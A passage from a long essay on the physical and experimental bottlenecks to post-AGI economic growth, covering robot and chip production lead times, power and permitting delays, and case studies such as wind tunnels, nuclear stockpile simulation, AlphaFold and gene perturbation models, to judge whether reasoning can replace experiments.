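| Costlier minerals and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and in installing equipment | 14 months |
| Consumption, at a level set by a standard economic rule | 26 months |

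Robots are a small part of the cost. If robots and computing were both ten times as expensive, the economy would take 18 months to double instead of 11. Construction delays can matter as much. If new buildings became useful two years after they were paid for, doubling would take 17 months even with no other delays. Binder expects a much shorter wait, because robot crews might finish a factory in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days.

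The one-year figure applies to an economy already reorganised for growth, in which construction and machinery would make up more than a third of output, compared with about 6% in the US today. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder adds that if people still had to do one task in 20 and all displaced workers moved to those tasks, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

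Trammell and Korinek also conclude from economic theory that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, but Binder's calculation assumes that automation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

The tables also describe averages across a few broad electronics industries, but a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Electronics as a whole could have room to double even if ASML did not. In Binder's model, other products could make up for ASML's limit only if the economy could manage with less advanced chips.

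### Automation first, or better design first

Binder and Ege Erdil agree that broad automation could make growth explosive, but Erdil expects it to take a long time. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues that faster AI progress needs more chips and more data from real work, and that only a larger economy can supply them. He therefore expects little acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy. His median estimate for fully automating work that people can do remotely was about 20 years. Mines, building sites and supply chains would hold back growth in the meantime, because they would still need people.

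An engineer in *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* replies that this argument treats today's construction methods as fixed. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13% a year at its fastest, and China's electricity output grew by about 14% a year between 2004 and 2007. Better technology could allow faster growth than either. The engineer suspects that research, design and coordination limit the production of valuable equipment more than slow machines do. An MRI scanner can cost over $1 million largely because skilled people design and build its specialised parts in small numbers. If AI did that work cheaply, scanners could become much cheaper without any factory running faster.

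The argument is convincing for scanners but much less so for copper or cement, where most of the cost is in machinery, fuel and ore. An expanding economy needs a lot of both kinds of product. The engineer's other example is solar power, where one physical limit on growth is high. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy running only on new panels could roughly double its energy supply each year. That is far above the threshold for explosive growth, although the calculation leaves out the factories that make the panels.

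### How many robots factories can make

Current robot production shows how far industry is from being able to build copies of itself. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates robot output in 2025 and how quickly it had been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
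| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Output of humanoid robots has grown fast, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, which do useful factory work, has grown slowly. That slow growth reflects demand for machines that can do only a few jobs. Demand for a robot that could do most manual work would be far greater.

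Wartime production shows how fast manufacturing can grow when demand suddenly jumps. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, demand shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, which no robot company can do. Even with that power and unlimited funds, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

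A determined company might build a robot factory in six to nine months in China, but it takes two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant to make robots takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

Precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, have the tightest supply of any robot part. The world's entire output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times as many as companies made in 2025. Manufacturers can add capacity fairly easily because reducers require far less precision than computer chips.

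If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they don't account for robots building robots. Even if production started at 10 million a year and doubled every year, it would take about eight years to make 2.5 billion robots. Large numbers of robots would be useful only if they could handle varied work.

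Magnets could be a harder constraint to overcome. In an essay on the robot boom, the Foundation for American Innovation explains that robot motors need magnets containing rare metals such as dysprosium, which hardly anyone produces outside China's sphere of influence. A new refinery elsewhere could supply these metals after a few years, but until then the Chinese government could withhold exports no matter what price a foreign robot maker offered.

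### From ordering a chip to using it

AI chips are harder to make than robots. A factory prints the processors on silicon wafers, layer by layer, in many hundreds of sequential steps. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, says this takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant joins the memory to the processors, and technicians then install and connect the finished chips. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* gives four months as the time taken to assemble a cluster of more than 1,000 of its chips for the drug company Eli Lilly.

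| Step | Rough duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processors | 14–20 weeks | Physical steps in sequence, and waiting between machines |
| Making the memory, at the same time | About 6 months | Physical steps, plus a queue when factories are full |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Physical work, plus a queue when lines are full |
| Assembling the cluster | Up to 4 months | Physical work |
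| Building a large data centre | 2–3 years | Construction, waiting for equipment, and permits |
| Connecting it to the grid | Up to 7 years in the most crowded areas | Mostly queues, studies and permits, then new power lines |

If every supplier had spare capacity and the data centre was ready, the chips could be running a little under a year after the order. Some of that time is avoidable. Chip factories keep their expensive machines as busy as possible, so wafers spend much of their time waiting for the next machine. Manufacturers already move urgent batches ahead of the others, and a factory with spare machines could process every batch that quickly, at a higher cost.

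Buildings and electricity take longer. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, hundreds of planned American data centres would each need more than 300 megawatts, and developers often finish such sites in two or three years. Utilities have never had to supply so many customers of this size so quickly. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

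Physically connecting a site to the grid takes much less than seven years. The rest of that time is spent waiting behind other applicants, studying the effect on the grid, getting approval for new lines and waiting for transformers. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that opposes current energy policy, considers the main obstacles institutional and regulatory. It has a reason to blame the rules, but chip factories show a similar pattern. The engineering firm Exyte estimates that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The physical constraints are the same in both countries, so at least half of the American time comes from permits, organisation and less experienced builders.

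### What high prices can fix

When a part runs short, its price rises and the buyers who value it most outbid the others. How much this helps AI companies depends on how much of the supply they already use. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's output of advanced processors, but over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the advanced packaging capacity their chips need. They could in principle have obtained about eight times as many processors by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but buying all the remaining HBM and packaging capacity would have given them at most 11% more of either.

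Memory makers could respond to high prices fairly quickly by switching production from ordinary memory to HBM. But Micron, one of the three big manufacturers, says HBM uses about three times as much silicon for the same amount of storage, so the shortage spread to memory for phones and computers. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved all the memory it could make in 2026. Micron does not expect the first output from its new Idaho factory until mid-2027, so in late 2026 most extra memory still has to come from existing plants.

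Manufacturers also hesitate to build, because earlier memory booms ended with too many factories and collapsing prices. Large advance orders reduce that risk. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had passed $50 billion by early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *TSMC is Reportedly Overwhelmed by Advanced Packaging Demand* (Zuhair) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, has moved some packaging production schedules forward by up to a year.

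So far, investment has kept supply growing fast despite the shortages. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter ending in January 2026 was $68.1 billion, 73% more than a year earlier. Fortune later reported $96.2 billion for the quarter ending in July, up 106%. Higher prices account for some of this growth, so the number of chips may have grown less. They also weaken the loop in which AI revenue pays for more computing, because each dollar buys fewer chips.

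Investment in electricity is rising too. The Information reported around the end of 2025 that American utilities planned to invest $1.1 trillion over five years, twice their rate over the previous ten. Developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection can use dedicated power stations. The pipeline company Williams, for example, is building gas plants for a Meta data centre in Ohio. But so many developers are doing this that gas turbines now have a waiting list as well. High prices will pay for more turbine factories, which will relieve the shortage after a few years.

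Paying more does little where officials decide the order in which projects proceed. Grid operators have mostly handled applications in order of arrival, so a company willing to pay ten times as much for a connection could still wait behind a speculative project that will never be built. Operators can change these rules, and some have begun charging deposits to discourage weak applications. In December 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to speed up permits, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

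Local opposition has already stopped some American data-centre projects, and it is harder to overcome with money. Some communities accept a data centre in return for tax revenue or a new power line. But when an electricity shortage raises household bills, residents have another reason to oppose new data centres.

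## Whether better reasoning can replace experiments

AI could avoid the long waits for cell cultures and clinical trials if it could work out the results without running the experiments. Experiments would then do little to slow growth, provided that four claims are true:

1. Existing data contain much more information than people have extracted from them.
2. A better reasoner could extract it with a feasible amount of computing.
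3. A few well-chosen experiments could settle whatever was still unknown.
4. Those experiments would be quick.

There is good evidence that old data contain information nobody has noticed, but much less evidence that the experiments still needed after analyzing those data would be few and quick. The two claims need separate evidence because an AI might learn far more from old medical records than doctors have and still need a ten-year trial to check its conclusion.

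### General relativity before the eclipse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest case that better reasoning could replace many experiments in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even minds a thousand times faster than ours would sometimes have to wait for results, but they think these minds would need far fewer results than people expect. Their main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

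The theory's most famous test came in May 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse. General relativity predicts that light grazing the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and the photographs supported it. But astronomers already had strong evidence from Mercury, whose oval orbit slowly rotates. Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century unexplained, even after astronomers accounted for the pull of the other planets, and Einstein's theory gave the right figure for the remainder.

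Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scientists gave too little weight to Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity because the observations were older than the theory. Counting only new observations protects against hindsight and cheating, but a careful reasoner would not need that protection. They are right in this case, because general relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to match Mercury's orbit.

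They also say the theory waited eight years for its test, but Einstein completed it in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The eight-year figure fits only his preliminary prediction from 1911, which gave half the correct bending of light. He corrected the error through further theoretical work before anyone had managed to measure the bending, which supports their argument better than the length of the wait does.

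A 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, includes similar cases. Physicists accepted Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, long before experiments around 1940 showed that fast-moving particles decay more slowly. Astronomers agreed that the Earth orbits the sun long before 1838, when one of them first measured the small yearly shift in a star's position that this motion causes.

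People have also been slow to use what they already had. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog post defending the power of superhuman intelligence, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope, though poor glass, rather than a failure of thought, may explain part of that delay.

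### The measurements behind Einstein's theory

Einstein developed general relativity without running experiments himself, but he relied on many by other people. The best known is Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that physicists at the time believed light travelled through a substance called the ether. Michelson and Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths, expecting the Earth's motion through the ether to delay one beam, but found no detectable difference.

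Textbooks often present special relativity as the answer to the Michelson-Morley experiment's failure to detect motion through the ether. Nielsen says in the interview that the experiment was not decisive for Einstein, who later was not even sure he had known of it. It also ruled out only some theories of the ether, and Michelson kept believing in the ether until he died. The path from data to theory was therefore much less direct than textbooks suggest.

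Einstein could then find by reasoning alone that special relativity conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity. In special relativity nothing can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. Both theories still depended on measurement, because Newton's summarised generations of planetary observations and the equations for light summarised decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism. Experiments since Galileo's time had also shown that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, and Einstein made this the foundation of his new theory.

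Most of the ingredients of general relativity existed by 1865. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, astronomers had found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and James Clerk Maxwell had published his equations for light. A much better reasoner might therefore have reached the theory up to fifty years before Einstein did. In 1600, the same reasoner would have lacked the laws of electricity and had far too few observations of Mercury.

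It would also have had to guess which oddities mattered. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred that an unseen planet was pulling it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They explained oddities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Nielsen argues that nobody could have known in advance which case needed a new planet and which needed a new theory. Most such oddities turn out to have dull causes. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were drifting slightly off course, and the accepted explanation is that they gave off a little more heat in one direction.

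Sometimes reasoning cannot identify the right answer because the available data fit more than one. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that every atom's weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Most elements roughly fitted, but chlorine weighed 35.46, and no chemical purification changed that. Scientists took almost a century to discover that an element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights. A brilliant chemist might have guessed this much sooner, but could not have worked out the mixture from chlorine's average weight. A mixture of 77% atoms of weight 35 and 23% of weight 37 averages 35.46, and so does a mixture of 54% of weight 35 and 46% of weight 36. Choosing between them required an instrument that could separate the atoms.

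### The falling apple

Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim about old data in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the people of Earth are much cleverer than we are, and they see stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit (a yes-or-no digit) each second. After seven weeks they have a grid of 4.2 million bits, and then nothing more arrives for ten years. From a handful of grids they work out the physics of the senders' universe, and they eventually outwit the senders, who think far more slowly.

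Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information available to him. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that the video would not support even Newton's theory. In that theory, all masses attract one another. But the pull between two apples half a metre apart would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a light breeze pushes billions of times harder. The video would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. They would fall in just the same way inside an accelerating spaceship.

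More video would not help much either, because once the first 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the next 2,000 mostly show the same thing. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's article turn out to be computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could correctly deduce either theory from the pictures.

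titotal is answering a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Thinking of a theory is much easier than having good reason to believe it, and Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would seriously consider general relativity. But an engineer needs to know which theory is true. Even in the story, two rival theories of the first grid survive ten years of analysis by a planet of geniuses, and the second grid settles the question in about two minutes.

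Yudkowsky acknowledges that one more bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and that a bit uncorrelated with something provides no information about it. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias gives the example of a video of a falling rock, which reveals nothing about human psychology because any number of alien species could have made it. Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of data is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could represent and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It requires infinite computing power, so the data may contain information that no reasoner anyone could build would be able to extract.

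### Unknown laws, costly calculations and unmeasured facts

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. His examples combine three obstacles: scientists may not know the laws that govern a system, they may know the laws but lack the computing power to apply them, or they may not have measured the system's particular facts. Better reasoning helps with each to a different extent.

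Kelly uses particle physics as his example of unknown laws, writing that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. That is too strong, since theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, almost half a century before a collider detected it. But they could not be sure it existed, and their theory did not predict its mass. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, says intelligence probably reduced the cost of finding the particle by leading to better detectors, but physicists still had to build a huge accelerator.

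A calculation can be too large to carry out even when the laws are known perfectly. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of n particles, each with two possible states, may need 2^n numbers. For 50 particles that is about a million billion numbers, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A glass of water contains roughly 10^25 molecules. Nielsen notes that, as far as he knew, physicists had still not derived the standard equations for flowing water from quantum mechanics after two decades of active research.

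Scientists therefore rely on approximations. In *The AI Cargo Cult: The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (*Wired*, 2017), Kelly objects that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. He is right that a complete simulation would be no faster, but often the missing details don't matter. A computer can find the date of an eclipse in 2100 almost instantly while ignoring nearly everything about the moon except its motion. For chaotic systems such as the weather, though, small omissions soon make the forecast wrong.

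Better reasoning should help a great deal in finding good approximations, because that is an intellectual problem. Nielsen expects superhuman AI to discover many new phenomena hidden in existing theories. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Its inventors found it by thinking about known ideas in mathematics and computing.

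Better reasoning is much less help when nobody has measured the relevant facts. Nielsen imagines having a perfect theory of physics and infinite computing power, and concludes that we would still be surprisingly bad at medicine. Theory might show that a molecule like DNA is possible, but not that human bodies use it, which depends on accidents of evolution and has to be observed. The same is true of much of climate science, psychology and astronomy.

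A clever reasoner can still learn more from a few facts than people expect. Nielsen wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have reasoned its way to nuclear weapons. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun alone suggested an enormous unknown source of energy, since no known fuel could keep it burning. This is a good reply, but the reasoner could only suspect that such weapons might be possible, because it could not infer from sunlight that one rare form of uranium can sustain a chain reaction.

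Experts can also be unaware that they are missing a fact. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected it to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million because they had overlooked an important nuclear reaction. A more careful team might have noticed the gap in the calculation, but would probably have needed measurements to fill it.

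### How many tests a choice requires

Researchers can use information theory to calculate how far good reasoning can reduce testing. If exactly one of a million hypotheses is true and all are equally likely at the start, identifying the true one takes about 20 bits of information, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. An error-free yes-or-no test provides one bit if the researcher chooses a question that splits the remaining hypotheses in half.

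Choosing good questions can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. To find the correct hypothesis among a million equally likely ones, a researcher who checked them one at a time would need about 500,000 tests on average, compared with about 20 for one who ruled out half of the remaining ones with each test. No one can do better than about 20 with yes-or-no tests, because each provides at most one bit of information.

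Real tests make mistakes, so they provide less. If a test gives the right answer with probability q, whichever answer is right, the most information it can provide is

1 + q·log₂(q) + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

bits. For a test that is right 60% of the time, this is 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 bits. Reaching 20 bits then takes at least roughly 690 tests, however clever the reasoner.

| How often the test is right | Most information per test | Fewest tests to choose among a million hypotheses |
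|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | No number is enough |
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 69,000 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 690 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 106 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 38 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 22 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 20 |

These are averages for a perfect reasoner, so a real laboratory would need more tests. They also assume that errors in different tests are independent. If a contaminated chemical makes every test wrong in the same way, repeating the test does not help.

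Making the test right 90% of the time instead of 60% cuts the minimum number of tests from 690 to 38. A better reasoner could design the more accurate test, much as Cavendish removed the effect of draughts, but could not get the same information by thinking harder about a few dozen results from the old one. Prior knowledge also reduces the number. If existing data rule out all but a thousand of the hypotheses, only 10 bits are missing, which about 340 of the 60% tests could provide. Tests with more than two outcomes can provide more information each. With an instrument that reliably distinguished a thousand outcomes, two measurements could be enough to choose among a million hypotheses.

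People often overestimate how much information a conclusion needs. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes only 33 bits. *Think Twice* describes an experiment in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 42 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they could do so only because they had seen pictures of him before, and the 168 bits do not include that knowledge.

A few experiments may be enough when scientists have to choose among a limited set of explanations, such as two theories of gravity, but not when they are missing a long list of separate facts. Much of biology is closer to the second case. The human genome, for example, has about 3 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so specifying it from scratch takes up to 6 billion bits.

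### Better experiments instead of none

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing a bottleneck. It was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. These improvements sped up measurement, but researchers still had to sequence the DNA.

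Most of the alternatives to slow testing that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest are themselves better experiments. A reasoner might sometimes find the answer in old observations. Otherwise it could look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It could also build tools for faster experiments, such as a bacterium that makes every drug the researchers want to try, or one that responds to radio signals from an AI.

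They add that a designer can sometimes avoid having to answer a question by building something that works whichever answer is true. They say the first GPS satellites had one clock setting that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not. This works well for a satellite, but a patient can't safely take ten candidate drugs at once in case one works.

People already plan more carefully when a test is harder to run or repeat. Programmers release software that barely works and fix it afterwards because changes are easy to try. Engineers who build space probes check everything for years before launch and fit as many instruments as they can, since they may not get another chance. An AI that could easily do this much planning might do it for every slow experiment. That would reduce the number of experiments, but the remaining ones would still take time, just as a well-planned probe still takes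 years to reach its destination.

Some of the proposed shortcuts also need slow preparation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. In 1919, people would first have had to invent the rockets, satellites and clocks accurate enough to show the difference.

Kelly's strongest point is that no amount of intelligence speeds up a cell's metabolism. *Think Twice* answers that researchers might build faster chemical systems that imitate the cell's processes, and that a better scientist might learn from ten experiments what others learn from a thousand. Both are possible, but the post gives no example of either. Kelly expects AI to make discovery significantly faster, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect some waiting, so they disagree about how long the delay would be, and none of them estimates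 it.

A fast substitute for a slow experiment also needs checking against the slow one, as Kelly points out. Suppose an AI finds a three-week blood test that seems to predict the result of an 18-month Alzheimer's trial. Checking the prediction would take at least one full trial, and probably several. If the test held up, companies could use it to compare similar drugs, so the long wait would mainly delay the first few. But a drug that worked in a new way might change the blood test result without helping patients, so it would need its own 18-month trial.

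## Where calculation has replaced experiment and where it has not

Scientists and engineers have been trying to replace slow experiments with calculation for decades, so the results of many attempts are known. Calculation can screen designs so that only the best few are tested, or it can replace the test. Screening is common and often makes most experiments unnecessary. Replacing the final test is rare and usually depends on a great many earlier tests.

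### Wings and wind tunnels

Physicists have known the equations for flowing air since the 1840s. But turbulent air contains swirls far smaller than a wing, and no computer can simulate all of them around an airliner. Programs for computational fluid dynamics (CFD) therefore approximate the small swirls with formulas that engineers have adjusted to fit measurements.

Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels in 1980 to settle the design of its 767, according to *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (Garrett, 2006), a Boeing director's evidence to the US Senate. About 25 years later, it tested 11 for the 787, and the tunnel results matched the calculations. That is a cut of 86%, but it could be nearer 80%, because Boeing (2003) gave the 767's total only as "more than 50". Boeing screened designs by simulation instead, and a chart in *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) shows the number of simulations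 rising about sixtyfold over the same period.

Boeing (2004) still planned more than 15,000 hours of wind tunnel time for the 787, equal to 20 months of running day and night.

CFD is most accurate at cruising speed, when air flows smoothly over the wing. It is much less accurate during takeoff and landing, when the flaps are out and air can break away from their surface. Designers need to know a wing's maximum lift with the flaps out, because it determines how slowly the aircraft can safely fly. NASA set researchers the goal of predicting maximum lift as accurately as flight tests measure it, with a target error below 5%.

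*The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a NASA workshop on this goal. The participants agreed that simulations had improved substantially, but nobody had yet shown that the leading method could predict maximum lift for a realistic aircraft shape that researchers hadn't already used to check their programs. At gentler angles to the airflow, the method often did worse than older methods that need less computation. The participants did not consider such simulations ready for general design work, let alone for certifying an aircraft as safe.

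Aircraft structures also need physical tests. Air & Space's *Then & Now* quotes the executive in charge of developing the 787, who described the basis of certification as "analysis supported by test". *A Composite Commercial Jet Takes Wing* (Talbot, 2010) recounts how a 2009 load test revealed layers of the 787's composite material separating where the wing meets the body. The repair delayed the first flight by almost six months. Boeing had never built an airliner mostly from composites, so its engineers had less experience to check their calculations against.

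Garrett hoped better computers would cut the number of wings tested to two or three and shorten part of the design process from 18 months to six. Almost twenty years later, NASA's Rich Wahls still considered wind tunnels indispensable, according to Aerospace America's *Collaboration Key to Advancing High-Confidence Design Analysis Tools for Safe, Efficient Aircraft* (2025). Duraisamy guesses in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that AI could speed up about 30% of the work that limits progress in commercial aviation. By Amdahl's law, even if AI made that 30% take no time, the whole process would be only 1.4 times as fast.

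### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States has gone further with nuclear weapons and given up the final test. It exploded more than 1,000 devices before stopping in 1992, and has since relied on simulation and smaller experiments to judge whether its ageing warheads would work.

Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* describes how scientists check simulations of a nuclear explosion. They divide the explosion into its component processes and measure each one in detail to check its simulation. They then combine the simulations and compare the result with data from past explosions. In some experiments, they x-ray an imploding metal that stands in for plutonium. In others, they use real plutonium, but too little to start a nuclear explosion.

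Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, recall that the planners of the US stewardship programme needed computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993, and wanted them within ten years. They got them, but they expected the programme to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about as much as explosive testing. Experiments have also continued. In 2026 the head of the agency that runs the programme told the Senate that it carries out "more than a thousand" non-explosive tests a year, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*.

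Some of those experiments have corrected the theory. Scientists found no large holes in plutonium from old warheads, or in plutonium to which they had added a faster-decaying form to avoid waiting decades for it to age. Many experts had expected helium bubbles to merge into such holes and weaken the metal. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most plutonium cores would last at least 85 years.

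Calculation was much less reliable for something nobody had done before. The best simulations suggested that the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, could ignite a capsule of fusion fuel, but years of attempts failed. Reis and colleagues explain that tiny flaws distorted the implosion much more than anyone had expected, and that even a plastic support 110 nanometres thick mattered. The laser achieved ignition in December 2022. By then the laboratory could combine its simulations with results from earlier shots, and it put the chance of ignition above 70% before the successful shot.

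Warheads are an easier problem because the designs are old, but calculation still has to account for differences between the designs that were tested and those that were deployed. Only a small fraction of the designs that the United States exploded were identical to those it deployed, according to the National Academies.

Officials have certified the nuclear stockpile every year. President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing in October 2025. Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reports that in March 2026 officials had not decided what any tests would involve. In May, the energy secretary said there was still no technical need for explosions. The certifications and the secretary's statement are good evidence that experts trust the simulations, but weaker evidence that the simulations are right, because nobody has compared a prediction with a new American nuclear explosion since 1992.

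### AlphaFold and fifty years of protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape can take months or years, because researchers often have to grow a crystal of the protein before they can x-ray it. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes from the chain alone about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as people had measured.

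AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 measured structures, which biologists had been collecting in a public database since 1971. Duraisamy estimates that producing this data took perhaps 100,000 PhD-years. AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two parts of a protein chain touch, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues about the protein's shape.

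An x-ray pattern lacks some of the information needed to work out a protein's structure, and researchers often get the rest from specially labelled protein. The crystallographer Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues took 215 sets of x-ray data that other teams had analysed this way and used AlphaFold's predictions instead. An automatic procedure recovered most of the structure in 87% of cases. Many of the teams could have skipped the labelling, but they would still have needed a crystal and an x-ray pattern.

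Terwilliger and colleagues also compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with experimental data and found substantial errors in about 10% of the parts predicted with the highest confidence. They recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses. A biologist can often use one to plan the next experiment, but a drug designer who needs the exact position of a few atoms should check it experimentally.

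AlphaFold 2 predicts a single static shape, but many proteins work by moving. It often gives almost the same shape for a healthy protein and for a mutant that cannot fold properly. Later versions predict how proteins fit with other molecules, but researchers still can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it would help a patient.

### How cells respond to genetic changes

To find new drug targets, researchers want to know how a cell reacts when they make a gene more or less active. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs, far too many to test. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells and used them to predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

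*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven neural networks with deliberately simple formulas. One test used data from an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. The formula in this test combined the separate effects of the two genes in each pair. If raising one gene's activity doubles the activity of a third gene and raising another's triples it, the formula predicts that raising both multiplies it by six. Every network made larger errors than this formula, which used no data on pairs.

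The most interesting gene pairs are those with an unexpected joint effect. About 4% of the measurements showed such an effect, and no neural network was better at finding these cases than a rule that always predicts an unchanged cell. The networks also failed to consistently beat a simple average of past results when predicting the effect of changing a gene they had not seen changed before.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reached a similar result at Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, and *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as leading methods across ten datasets. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), predictions that reuse the results of similar past experiments score 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match with the observed changes. If the method always picked the most similar past experiments, it would score 0.59.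 Better reasoning about the existing data could therefore help a great deal, but even perfect choices would leave much of the response unexplained.

Some newer results favour neural networks. The simple average has a small error because most genetic changes have similar effects, but it gives the same answer for every gene, so a biologist can't use it to choose between them. *STRAND* (2026) scores models on whether they tell the changes apart. A simple linear model scored 5.0, the same as guessing, while the new network scored 7.1 to 7.2. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) also reports a network that beats several simple methods. Both results come from the developers of the new models, and a recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as open.

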